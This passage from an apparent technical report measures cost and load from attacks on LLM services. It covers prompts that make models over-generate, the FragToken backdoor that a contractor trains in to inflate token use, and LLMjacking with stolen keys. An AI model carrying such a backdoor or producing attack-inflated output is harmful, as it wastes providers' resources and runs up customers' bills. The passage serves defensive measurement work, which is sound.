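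Other schedulers give more weight to memory. The survey *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) describes some that order requests by how much cache they will probably need, and others that favour requests whose text is already in the cache. Favouring cached text raises throughput but doesn't ensure fairness, since a customer who keeps repeating one long prompt could go first every time. More recently, *Cascade* (2026) tries to combine fairness with high goodput by using the slack in each request's latency target, and *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) addresses fairness for agents.

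### Output length with and without an attack

Researchers who study attacks generally use a much simpler measure than a weighted count. They compare the average number of output tokens a model produces for ordinary prompts with the average for attack prompts.

In an early example, *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama 2 7B, a small chat model. Its answers normally averaged 128 tokens, and the longest of 50 had 178. Under attack, the average was 6,019 tokens and the longest answer had 7,382. The researchers remarked that the server should have had a stricter limit on length.

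*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark to try to make such results comparable. It ran four small models 1,000 times each and limited each answer to 16,384 tokens. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models with the same limit, using attacks that make a model keep writing doubts about its conclusions. The table gives its results for 100 school maths problems.

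| Study | Model | Normal output | Output under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 128 | 6,019 | 47 |
| Manu and colleagues | Phi-3-mini | 2,687 | 11,061 | 4.1 |
| Manu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 1,477 | 8,342 | 5.6 |
| Manu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat | 369 | 2,055 | 5.6 |
| Manu and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | 1,671 | 3,113 | 1.9 |
| Miao and colleagues | R1-7b | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 |
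| Miao and colleagues | QwQ-32b | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3 |
| Miao and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8 |

The ratios depend heavily on the normal length. Phi-3-mini produced nearly as many tokens under attack as R1-7b did, but its ratio is far lower because its normal answers were already long. Its ratio also couldn't have exceeded 6.1, which is the 16,384-token maximum divided by its normal length of 2,687 tokens. Under attack, 46% of its answers reached that maximum, so the average would have been higher without the limit, by an unknown amount.

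Miao and colleagues tested the attack on each model with three sets of maths problems, giving nine results in all. R1-7b's 31.5, the figure most likely to appear in a headline, is the highest. The median is 7.5, and the lowest is about 1.7.

The choice of comparison can determine whether an attack appears to have any effect. Manu and colleagues tested one of their methods on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model and measured output length as a multiple of the model's context window, the amount of text it is designed to handle at once. Attack prompts averaged 0.49, about twice the 0.24 for ordinary instructions but no higher than the 0.50 for short strings of random words.

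Dividing the token count by the context window also makes it harder to compare load across models. An answer of 8,000 tokens scores about 2 on a model with a window of 4,096 tokens and 0.008 on one with a window of a million, though the long-window model may well have done more work. The ratio is useful for studying why a model fails to stop, but the token count is a better measure of load.

In *ThinkTrap*, Li and colleagues tested eight models, a wider range than in the other studies, including commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. They capped answers at 4,096 tokens and reported lengths as a share of that limit. They also counted the tokens used to search for a working attack prompt, which most studies leave out. Four models produced maximum-length answers after a search of 10,000 tokens, and the other four needed up to 100,000.

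Reaching 4,096 tokens is fairly weak evidence of an attack on a reasoning model. In Miao and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32b averaged 3,956 tokens on one set of maths problems with no attack. An operator who treated every answer above 4,000 tokens as hostile would therefore flag many legitimate maths answers.

Attack results also don't carry over reliably from one model to another. Prompts that *ThinkTrap* found for one DeepSeek model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models, though they worked better on models trained on the same examples. A report of an output-length attack should therefore give the exact model and version.

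Nor does a large rise in output length show up clearly in a service's average. If a share s of requests are attacks and each has r times the normal output, the average rises by a factor of

1 + s(r − 1)

If r = 31.5 and 1% of requests are hostile, the average token count rises by only about 30%, which a busy service might see on a normal day without an attack. The longest answers and the total tokens for each account are more informative.

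Long answers may not delay other users either, as the latency tests showed. *Chatter Attack* adds some evidence. Miao and colleagues ran R1-7b on one A800, a data-centre GPU, and made 10% of requests hostile. The average number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4, but the cache was only 17% full. The first token arrived after 40 milliseconds instead of 22, a difference no chat user would notice. In a similar run, generation slowed from about 80 tokens per second to under 60, and they concluded that the attack severely hindered the service. That conclusion seems too strong for those figures, although they also report complete failures in extreme cases.

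### When the count itself misleads

All of these studies assume that longer answers need more tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *FragToken* that an attacker can make a model use more tokens without lengthening the text of its answer. A tokeniser, the program that converts text to tokens, normally has one standard way to divide up a text, but a model can also produce the same word from several smaller pieces. The attacker is a contractor who trains the model to prefer small pieces before delivering it to the company that will run it.

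Averaged over three sets of test questions, the four altered models used between 1.99 and 2.46 times the standard number of tokens for the text they wrote. In a test with 50 ordinary questions, one altered model generated 834 tokens per answer instead of 326 and took 2.44 times as long. The visible answers became 10% shorter, so an operator who estimated work from characters would have concluded that the load had fallen slightly.

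Because every user's request triggers the extra work, looking for suspicious accounts won't help. Five standard checks for strange prompts or repetitive answers flagged 18% of the altered model's exchanges, compared with 22% for the original model. A more direct test is to run the finished answer through the standard tokeniser again and calculate

tokens the model generated ÷ tokens in the standard version

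The original models scored 1.00 on this measure. Calculating it directly requires the model's actual token records. A customer who receives only text can calculate it only by comparing the text with the billed number of output tokens, and hidden reasoning tokens would make that comparison unreliable.

Ordinary tokenisers also have different vocabularies, so the same document might come to 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,200 for another. The gap can be wider for code or for languages other than English. When Manu and colleagues tried attack prompts made for Llama on other models, they therefore had to convert the tokens back into text and retokenise it. A change of tokeniser can also suddenly raise a service's token counts even if people send the same text. To compare attacks on different models, researchers can run all the text through one named tokeniser, as long as they also keep the original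 counts for calculating load and cost.

Limiting the number of tokens in each answer can help a good deal. In Miao and colleagues' service, lowering the maximum to 8,192 tokens reduced the average number of requests in progress from 17.4 to 6.2. *ThinkTrap* reports a much worse result on a server with four old RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. Ten attack requests a minute slowed the server badly even with a maximum of 256 tokens, and only a maximum of 128 kept it stable. But ten answers of 256 tokens a minute is only 43 tokens per second, less than many services generate for a single user. A server that can't manage that would struggle with ordinary customers too, so the test is poor evidence that length limits don't work.

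The bigger problem is that a limit on each answer doesn't limit a whole task. An agent that makes 30 calls with a maximum of 8,192 tokens each can generate 245,760 tokens without exceeding the limit. If every answer also stays in its history, the agent sends those answers back as another 3.6 million input tokens, most of them probably cached. An operator needs to label every call, including calls by helper agents, with the identifier of the task that started it, and add up the tokens for each task.

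Even that total leaves out some use of the server. While an agent waits for a search or a program to finish, the server may keep the agent's cache in GPU memory so that the next round can start quickly. In that case, a ten-minute wait takes up memory for ten minutes but adds no tokens to the count.

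## Calculating the cost of a request

The memory that an agent holds while it waits can cost the provider money without adding anything to the customer's bill. People who talk about the cost of a request can therefore mean quite different amounts:

- The price is what the customer pays.
- The average cost is what the provider spends on its GPUs in some period, divided by the work they do in that period.
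- The marginal cost is what one additional request costs the provider, including any income it loses because the request takes the place of other work.

When a business's chatbot is attacked, the business loses the price its AI provider charges for the attacker's requests. The provider loses the marginal cost of processing them, which can be far below or far above that price.

### What the customer pays

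Most providers charge by the million tokens, with a separate rate for each kind:

price = (F × p_F + C × p_C + W × p_W + O × p_O) ÷ 1,000,000 + fees

F is the number of fresh input tokens, C the number of cached input tokens, W the number of input tokens that the provider stores for later reuse, and O the number of output tokens, including reasoning tokens. Each p is the price per million tokens of the corresponding kind. OpenAI gives a simpler version, without W, in its rate card for enterprise customers.

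In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the same two prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a competing model. At those rates, the ordinary and heavy requests from earlier cost:

| | Ordinary request | Heavy request |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 1,000 tokens, $0.002 | 100,000 tokens, $0.20 |
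| Output | 300 tokens, $0.003 | 10,000 tokens, $0.10 |
| Total | $0.005 | $0.30 |

One heavy request per second therefore uses 3.5 Mbps of bandwidth and costs $25,920 a day, or 68 cents per megabyte of text.

Ordinary requests at 3.5 Mbps would cost even more, about $37,000 a day, which somewhat weakens the case against traffic figures. Prices depend on tokens, and tokens are roughly proportional to bytes of text, so the bill for plain text follows traffic fairly closely. But the heavy requests put far more load on GPU memory, so a customer comparing bills and a provider comparing GPU use could easily disagree about which of the two loads is worse.

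The same tokens can also have several prices. OpenAI charges half the standard rate for work that can wait, double for its fast mode and six times as much for its fastest mode, so the heavy request could cost from $0.15 to $1.80. On OpenAI's enterprise rate card, the input price usually doubles for requests above 272,000 input tokens. Anthropic's recent models have no such surcharge. At a base price of $2 per million input tokens, a 300,000-token prompt would cost $1.20 under OpenAI's rule and $0.60 under Anthropic's.

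Fees matter most for agents. Both companies charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the normal input price for the returned text. Suppose an agent runs 20 searches to answer one short question, and each search adds a web page of about 2,500 tokens. The fees come to $0.20 and the pages to at least $0.10, so the question costs as much as the heavy request.

### What a token costs the provider on average

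The provider pays for GPUs by the hour, whether it rents them or spreads the cost of buying them over their working life. Its average cost is

cost per million tokens = GPU price per hour × 1,000,000 ÷ tokens served per hour

The hourly price is usually easy to find, but the number of tokens served per hour is harder to determine because it depends on how busy the server is. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured this on an H100, a common data-centre GPU that cost $6.98 an hour. The GPU ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and every request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens.

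| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 s |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 s |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 s |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 s |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 s |
| 200 | $0.31 | 3.7 s |

The GPU costs $6.98 an hour in every row. It produces about 255 tokens per second at one request per second and about 6,200 at full load. Calculating the cost per token from the GPU's maximum speed therefore understates it about 24-fold for a nearly idle server.

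An attack can therefore lower the average cost per token. If a server is handling one legitimate request per second and an attacker adds 24 more of the same size, the average falls from $7.60 to $0.37. A manager who watches only that figure would think the service had become much more efficient. If the provider can identify legitimate users, it can avoid this error by dividing the total cost by only the tokens they receive. The cost per legitimate token stays at $7.60 while the server has room for everyone and rises once the attack crowds legitimate users out.

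Promising customers fast service also raises the average cost, because the provider has to leave some capacity unused. Patil looked for the cheapest load at which 99% of requests got a first token within 300 milliseconds and needed no more than 50 milliseconds per token after that. Across six combinations of model and number format, meeting these limits cost between 13% and 91% more than running the GPUs at full capacity.

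Patil used random text and turned off prompt caching, so a real service would probably have lower costs. The figures also assign the whole cost, including prefill, to output tokens, so they are unsuitable for the heavy request, which has ten times as much input as output.

### Hardware, batch size and speed

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research company, runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, that counts input and output tokens together. Its page *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* compares the H100 with the GB200 NVL72, a newer system that links 72 GPUs in one rack. Each request has about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The estimated hourly costs, from July 2026, are $1.17 per H100 and $1.86 per GB200 for a very large company that owns its hardware.

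| Tokens per second promised to each user | H100, cost per million tokens | H100, requests in progress | GB200, cost per million tokens | GB200, requests in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | $0.59 | 95 | $0.082 | 1,554 |
| 77 | $1.45 | 31 | $0.091 | 588 |
| 100 | $2.18 | 16 | $0.11 | 333 |

To give each H100 user 100 tokens per second instead of 54, the provider has to cut the batch from 95 requests to 16, which nearly quadruples the cost per token. The same increase in speed raises the cost per token by only about a third on the GB200. (The two systems have different numbers of GPUs, so batch sizes can be compared only within a column.) The GB200 costs 59% more per hour but is 7 times cheaper per token at the slowest speed and 20 times cheaper at the fastest.

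At these rates, the heavy request's 110,000 tokens would cost the provider between $0.009 and $0.24. Both figures are probably too low, because the benchmark's requests are much shorter, and longer requests take more computation per token. These costs are for DeepSeek R1, so they can't be used with the $0.30 that OpenAI would charge for a different model to calculate a profit margin.

Tokens cost more when a service delivers them to each user faster. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe one configuration in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. At the same hourly price per GPU, each token would cost about 30 times as much.

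The hardware ranking can change too. For DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* gives $5.92 for the GB200 but $1.41 for the B300, another recent NVIDIA GPU. With long agent conversations instead of short requests, none of the four chips with results could reach that speed. A provider's cost estimate for an attack therefore has to include the model, the hardware, the request lengths and the speed, since changing any of them can change the cost several-fold.

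### What one more request costs the provider

The marginal cost depends mostly on whether the server has room. Suppose a provider charges $2 and $10 for the 70-billion-parameter model on the eight-GPU server described earlier. The heavy request then has at least five different costs:

| Figure | Heavy request |
|---|---|
| Price to the customer | $0.30 |
| Average cost if the provider owns the GPUs, at $1.17 an hour each | $0.05 |
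| Average cost if it rents them, at $6.98 an hour each | $0.30 |
| Marginal cost on an idle server | under $0.01 |
| Marginal cost on a full server | up to $15 in lost sales |

The two average costs assume that the server is full of heavy requests. It has room for 13 at once, and each takes about 250 seconds, so each accounts for a thirteenth of the server's cost over that time. Both averages leave out prefill, which would raise them.

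A request to an idle server adds only the cost of electricity, because the provider has already paid for the GPUs and would otherwise have earned nothing from them. If the server draws an extra 4 kilowatts for a little over a minute, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs less than a cent.

On a full server, the heavy request keeps other requests out. In those 250 seconds, the same share of memory could have held about 3,000 ordinary requests, one after another, which would have brought in $15 at $0.005 each. The true loss is probably much lower, because those requests contain 3 million prompt tokens in total, and prefill might well have become the bottleneck before memory did. The provider also loses a sale only if the customer gives up. If the displaced requests run later, the provider still receives the income, and the loss is the customers' time.

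Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to crowding on shared AI services. The list price doesn't rise when a server fills up, so the sender of the heavy request pays $0.30 whether the request delays nobody or hundreds of people. *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026) uses a related idea, the shadow price, for the revenue a provider gives up to meet a stricter target for service quality. A provider that knows its shadow price can estimate what it costs to keep customers' answers fast during an attack.

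Automatic scaling complicates this further. If one extra request pushes a queue over its threshold, the provider may start another eight-GPU server, which costs about $56 for an hour at the rental rate above. Charging all of that to the last request would be unfair. For an attack, the provider can compare its total spending with what it would have spent without the attack, instead of adding up the marginal cost of each request.

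### What distorts the figures

**Cached input.** A cached token costs 5% of the normal input price on GPT-6.1 Sol and 10% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. If OpenAI's servers already hold the heavy request's whole prompt, the request costs $0.11 instead of $0.30. If the customer pays to store the prompt for 30 minutes, the first request costs $0.35. Caching saves more for agents. Input for the agent described earlier, which sends 1.17 million input tokens over 30 rounds, would cost $2.34 at the full price but about $0.28 with caching.

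Caching can also make a provider's cost per token a misleading guide to its cost per request. On a B300 running Qwen3.5, an open model, InferenceX gives a cost of $0.119 per million tokens for short requests but only $0.019 for agent traffic, probably because much of the agents' input is cached. The median agent request has 140,000 input tokens, so it still costs the provider about $0.0027, more than twice the $0.0011 for a short request.

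**Reserved capacity.** Some customers pay a fixed price for a set amount of capacity. An attack on one of them adds nothing to the bill until that capacity runs out. After that, either the customer's own users get errors or the extra requests go to a more expensive service. Multiplying the attacker's tokens by the list price would greatly overstate this customer's extra spending. For providers, Patil puts the price of reserved GPUs and spot GPUs (spare capacity that the cloud company can take back) at 30–70% of the ordinary hourly rate.

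Many programs send a request again if the answer takes too long. If half of all attempts time out and the program keeps trying, each answer takes two attempts on average. The customer may also pay for the attempts that timed out, depending on the provider's billing rules and how far each attempt got. Anthropic, for instance, doesn't charge for a web search that ends in an error. Retries can raise legitimate users' bills during an attack, so an investigator who counts only the attacker's requests may miss part of the cost.

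**Hidden reasoning tokens.** If the service generates 9,700 hidden reasoning tokens before the ordinary request's 300 visible tokens, the request costs $0.102 instead of $0.005. An estimate based only on the visible text would be about 20 times too low. According to OpenAI's rate card, a higher reasoning setting can raise the total even though the price per token stays the same.

The stream of heavy requests costs $1,080 an hour, so it would cost about $8,600 if nobody noticed it for eight hours. When customers buy Claude through Amazon's cloud marketplace, Anthropic reports their usage to Amazon every hour and the invoice comes monthly. The Amazon bill combines all usage in one line, so it doesn't show whether input, output or searches caused an increase. Anthropic's console shows a breakdown in real time. A customer can also calculate the cost immediately by multiplying the token counts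 in each response by the current prices, then check the total against the invoice.

### Comparing costs from different years

Tokens cost far more a few years ago. OpenAI's *Pricing* list from September 2026 still included a June 2023 version of GPT-4, at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. The ordinary request costs $0.048 on that model and $0.005 on GPT-6.1 Sol. A $10,000 attack would therefore take about 208,000 ordinary requests on the old model, 2 million on GPT-6.1 Sol, and 40 million on GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest flagship model.

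How much to adjust for falling prices depends on what the comparison is meant to hold constant. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. For the research group Epoch AI, they tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a difficult science exam cost about $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3-mini. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for $0.0004 per question.

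This doesn't mean that a victim's bill for the same attack would fall 13-fold in a year. Most businesses don't move to the cheapest adequate model every time a new one comes out. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that they fell only about 7% a year for models that stayed on sale. Adjusted for the capability of the models available, prices fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. If each of these rates continued, the $26,000-a-day attack would cost very different amounts a year later:

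| What stays the same | Fall in one year | Cost per day after one year |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 7% | $24,000 |
| The capability, at typical list prices | 40% | $16,000 |
| The benchmark score, with the cheapest model that reaches it | 92% | $2,000 |

The first row best reflects what happens to a business that keeps its chatbot on one model, though an average can hide sudden changes. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Sol's price on 21 August 2026, by 20% for input and a third for output. The cost of the heavy request fell from $0.80 to $0.60. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, records that GPT-5.6 Luna had become 80% cheaper three weeks earlier. An attack on Luna that continued at the same rate through that change would have looked on the bill as if it had mostly stopped.

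To compare two attacks, it is usually better to calculate both bills from the same dated price list than to use a price index. The calculation uses each attack's token counts, separated by kind. This removes the effect of price changes but not of changes in the models, since a newer model may use many more reasoning tokens for the same question. Zhu found no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, though the token counts behind that result came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

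## Measuring financial damage and the attacker's outlay

The cost of an attacker's requests is the number of tokens multiplied by the list price. The victim's loss can be higher, because it can also include refunds, extra capacity and lost sales, or lower if the provider cancels part of the bill. A full measurement also includes the attacker's own spending, because a cheap attack is easier to repeat.

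### From cloud computing to AI services

Attacks meant to run up a victim's bill are older than language models. In 2008 Christofer Hoff, a security architect, named them economic denial of sustainability, or EDoS. Cloud companies had begun to charge for computing power by use and to expand capacity to meet demand. An attacker could send requests that a customer's website handled without trouble, and the customer would have to pay for them. A contributor to *OBESEUS*, a discussion on a network operators' mailing list, quoted Hoff's comparison of ordinary DDoS to "blunt force trauma" and EDoS to "death by a thousand cuts". Cohen (2009), in *Cloud Attack*, described the aim as making the cloud's cost model unsustainable for the victim.

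Some people doubted that this needed a new name. SensePost's *EDoS is the new DDoS ?* (2009) mentions the objection that people who pay for bandwidth by the gigabyte had always faced the same risk. In *Pros and Cons of Cloud Computing in dealing with DDoS*, another discussion on the operators' list, one contributor made a similar point about click fraud, which means clicking on a rival's advertisements to use up its budget. Another thought customers could simply negotiate contracts that kept attack traffic off the bill.

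The critics were right that the economics weren't new. But a contract like that works only if both sides can agree on which requests were hostile, and SensePost noted how hard a clever attacker can make this. Without such a contract, cloud companies' usual terms make customers pay for all the computing they use, whether or not the requests were made in good faith, according to *Exploiting cloud utility models for profit and ruin*.

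The term "denial of wallet" became associated with serverless computing, in which a cloud company runs a customer's small programs, called functions, when something triggers them and charges by running time. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, defined the attack as the intentional, mass and continual triggering of functions, resulting in inflated bills that exhaust the victim's finances. They knew of no publicly recorded case, so they calculated what one might cost. If 1,000 hijacked machines each sent 2,000 requests an hour to a function that shrinks photographs, the bill would be about $40,000 a month.

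That is 1.44 billion requests, at about 0.003 cents each. At the AI prices used in the previous section, 8 million ordinary requests or 133,000 heavy ones would cost the same in total. Even for serverless functions, the number of requests predicted cost poorly. When Kelly and colleagues increased the width of the uploaded image from 540 to 8,640 pixels, the average running time rose 41-fold, from 0.24 to 9.9 seconds.

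Usage limits can turn denial of wallet back into denial of service, so the same requests can cause either kind of harm, depending on the victim's settings.

### How MITRE ATLAS separates outages from costs

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has a separate entry for each aim. "Denial of AI Service" covers attempts to degrade a service or shut it down. "Cost Harvesting" covers attempts to make the service more expensive for the victim, and since March 2026 it has had three subtypes:

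- Excessive Queries are large numbers of ordinary requests.
- Resource-Intensive Queries are requests that each need a lot of computation.
- Agentic Resource Consumption leads an agent to waste resources, for example through needless tool calls or by delegating tasks to itself in a loop.

The two main ATLAS entries, Denial of AI Service and Cost Harvesting, differ in the attacker's intent, but their methods overlap. The first includes inputs that need a lot of useless computation, and the second mentions delays and outages. An investigator who has only token counts and GPU readings may be unable to tell which entry applies. In one ATLAS case, an attacker with a victim's login for a chat application could send spam in the victim's name. ATLAS classes this as Financial Harm if the victim pays by the token, but as Denial of AI Service if the spam gets the victim banned.

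ATLAS rates the maturity of Denial of AI Service as "Demonstrated", Cost Harvesting as "Feasible" and Financial Harm as "Realized". These ratings fit the published evidence, in which people who stole access to use or sell it ran up the largest bills, and people trying to bankrupt someone ran up hardly any.

### Estimating the loss

A business can estimate its loss as

loss = (A − E) + R + C + S − W

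where A is its actual spending on the AI service during the attack and E is the spending it would have expected without one. R is refunds to its own customers, C is extra capacity that isn't already in A, S is the profit on lost sales, and W is whatever the provider waives.

Suppose a shop's chatbot normally costs $200 a day, and the bill for a three-day attack is $2,400. The excess is $1,800. The shop also refunds $100, pays $150 for a backup service, and loses 40 orders that would have earned a profit of $20 each. The provider waives $500. The loss is then

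$1,800 + $100 + $150 + $800 − $500 = $2,350

If the orders were for $100 each and the shop counted revenue instead of profit, the estimate would rise to $5,550. It would also be too high if some of those customers came back a week later and bought the same things.

The excess is the change in the bill, so it can understate the attacker's usage. If the attack made the chatbot so slow that real customers' usage fell to $100 a day, the attacker's requests cost $2,100, although the excess is only $1,800. For a provider that owns its GPUs, the excess may be little more than the cost of extra electricity, so refunds and lost sales probably make up most of the loss.

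E, what spending would have been without the attack, is usually the weakest part of the estimate because nobody can observe it. If spending during the attack is m times E, and the estimate of E is off by a fraction e, the estimated excess is off by a fraction e/(m − 1).

| Spending during the attack, compared with normal | Error in the excess if E is off by 20% |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 200% |
| 1.5 times | 40% |
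| 2 times | 20% |
| 10 times | 2% |
| 457 times | 0.04% |

The last row comes from a real bill. Tom's Hardware reported that someone with a stolen API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software, ran up $82,314 on an account whose bill was typically about $180 a month. Even if the owner's normal spending had doubled that month, the excess over that spending would have been only 0.2% smaller.

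For less extreme attacks, a business can test its prediction method on periods when nothing went wrong. If its predictions for past three-day periods were off by up to 15%, the shop's E is $600 give or take $90, and the excess is between $1,710 and $1,890, a range that shows the uncertainty a single figure would hide.

Slow attacks are much harder to measure. Kelly and colleagues warned of attacks that last for months and look like growing popularity. Suppose a company's monthly bill rises from $10,000 to $12,500. If normal growth would have been 5%, the excess is $2,000, but if it would have been 20%, the excess is only $500. After a few months, the attack's costs also become part of the history the company uses to calculate E.

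The actual spending can be uncertain for a while too. Tom's Hardware also relayed the account of a Reddit user in Japan whose bill grew from $44,000 to $128,000 even after the user had paused the service. This is one person's unconfirmed story, but an estimate based on the first figure would have left out about two-thirds of the charges.

### The cost ratio

The cost ratio compares the damage with the attacker's spending:

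cost ratio = extra cost to the victim ÷ attacker's outlay

Security researchers use a similar figure, the bandwidth amplification factor, for reflection attacks like those on DeepSeek. It is the number of bytes the reflecting servers send to the victim divided by the number the attacker sends to those servers. If an attacker sends 1 Mbps and 50 Mbps reaches the victim, the factor is 50.

Amplification can also produce a high cost ratio in the cloud, where traffic costs money. *Abusing Public Third-Party Services for EDoS Attacks*, by Wang, Xi and colleagues, showed that attackers could use it to run up victims' cloud bills at very low cost to themselves.

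The bandwidth factor is easier to measure than the cost ratio because it depends mostly on how the reflecting servers reply, and a researcher can test such a server without knowing anything about the victim. The cost ratio depends on prices, on whose losses count, and on how busy the victim's server is. Load matters because waits rise steeply only once the server's memory runs out, so the fifteenth hostile request might delay other users a great deal even if the tenth barely affected them.

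The ratio of financial damage to the attacker's outlay doesn't show how large an attack is. A ratio of 1,000 means only $10 of damage if the attacker spent one cent, and the ratio is infinite if the attacker spent nothing, so it's best to report both amounts alongside it. The outlay should also include preparation. In *ThinkTrap*, finding a working prompt took up to 100,000 tokens, or about $1 at $10 per million tokens, which adds little to the cost of each use if the attacker uses the prompt thousands of times.

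The table shows the ratio for four attackers. The numbers of requests and tool calls are invented, as are the outlays in the last three rows. The other figures come from the previous section's prices and the evidence below.

| Attacker | Outlay | Who bears the cost | Extra cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customer who sends one heavy request | $0.30 | The provider | Under $0.01 on an idle server, up to $15 on a full one | Under 0.03, up to 50 |
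| Free-tier user who opens one account and sends ten heavy requests | $0.10 | A business that pays for its free users | $3 | 30 |
| Thief who buys a stolen key and uses it for a day | $100 | The account holder | $100,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone who publishes a hostile tool that agents use 1,000 times | $10 | The agents' owners | $670 | 67 |

### When the attacker is a paying customer

An attacker who pays for requests can leave the provider better off. Keeping the eight-GPU server from the earlier example full of heavy requests for an hour costs the attacker about $56, at $0.30 per request. A provider that owns its GPUs spends about $9 an hour on all eight, so it makes about $47 from the attack if it loses no other sales.

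The other tenants lose time instead. If a company has 20 employees who each cost $50 an hour and can do nothing useful while they wait, an hour's wait costs it $1,000, or 18 times what the attacker spent. The provider's accounts would still show good financial results for that hour.

Such an attack needn't be expensive. In the latency tests described earlier, 42 cents was enough to cause long waits. The provider's profit may not last if tenants demand refunds or leave. But their complaints can take a while to affect its revenue, so a provider that looks for attacks only in its financial results could easily miss this one.

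Flat-rate subscriptions change the calculation because the attacker pays the same amount regardless of use. If an attacker pays $20 for a month and sends 1,000 heavy requests in that time that cost the provider an average of $0.05 each, the provider spends $50 and loses $30.

### Free-tier users

A free-tier attacker pays only to create new accounts, perhaps using disposable phone numbers or email addresses. The loss depends on who offers the free tier. The business in the table buys its tokens from a provider, so ten heavy requests cost it the list price of $3. If the provider ran the free tier itself, its average cost for the same requests would be about $0.50, and the cost ratio would fall from 30 to 5.

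Payment companies publish figures on free-tier abuse, but they also sell tools to prevent it, so they have a commercial interest in the figures. Anyone using such a figure needs to know how the company decided that several accounts belonged to one person, since colleagues in an office can share a network address and even a payment card. They also need to know whether the losses are at list price or at the provider's cost. Many of the people involved probably just want more free use, which costs the business money but isn't an attempt to shut it down.

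### Stolen credentials

LLMjacking means using stolen credentials to run a language model at someone else's expense. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes cases that cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases. The victims were in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region, and included financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) gives $1 million as the upper limit of the cost to a business.

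These are the worst cases, and companies that call in Mandiant have probably lost more than most. The figures are good evidence that six-figure daily bills happen, but not of what a typical loss is.

Theft on this scale would barely show up in a measure of traffic volume. At the earlier prices, $100,000 buys about 333,000 heavy requests. Spread over a day, that is about four requests per second and 14 Mbps of text. The same money buys 20 million ordinary requests, which would need only about 10 Mbps over a day.

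Estimates and actual bills are easily confused, as earlier figures show. In 2024 the security company Sysdig calculated that one attempted theft could have cost more than $46,000 a day if nobody had discovered it. MSSP Alert reported that Sysdig later raised its estimate to $100,000 a day, and described a victim who owed $30,000 after three hours. At that rate, a full day would cost $240,000, more than twice the raised estimate. But a few hours of use are a poor basis for a daily figure, because the thief may reach a usage limit or the victim may notice.

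Request counts alone don't measure financial damage, because the cost per request varies. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in the first two minutes. That many ordinary requests would cost $1,000 and that many heavy ones $60,000, while failed requests might have cost nothing. In another case, covered by Tom's Hardware, 60,000 requests produced a bill of $18,000 despite a $1,400 spending cap, or 30 cents per request, which matches the heavy-request estimate.

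Whether LLMjacking counts as denial of service is debatable. A thief usually wants the model to keep working and the owner not to notice. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports that attackers resell the access, which would be worthless if the service went down. ATLAS distinguishes Cost Harvesting from hijacking resources for the attacker's own use, and lists the impact of its LLMjacking case as Financial Harm. Kelly and colleagues define denial of wallet more broadly. Under their definition, the attacker must trigger the work intentionally but need not want the victim's bill to rise, so a similar theft of serverless computing could qualify.

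Theft can still deny service. GBHackers (2024) notes that it can use up the key owner's quota for a model and disrupt normal business. The owner may also have to cancel the stolen key, which stops any of the owner's programs that use it. It is probably best to record the financial loss in every case, and to call the theft denial of service only if the owner's own requests failed.

The cost ratio works badly here because a thief who buys a key for $100 and sells access for $5,000 profits from the attack. The loss can also move from the customer to the provider if the provider cancels a $100,000 bill. The provider then loses what it spent processing the requests, which would be about $17,000 if it owns the GPUs and the requests resemble the heavy request.

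### Content that makes other people's agents spend

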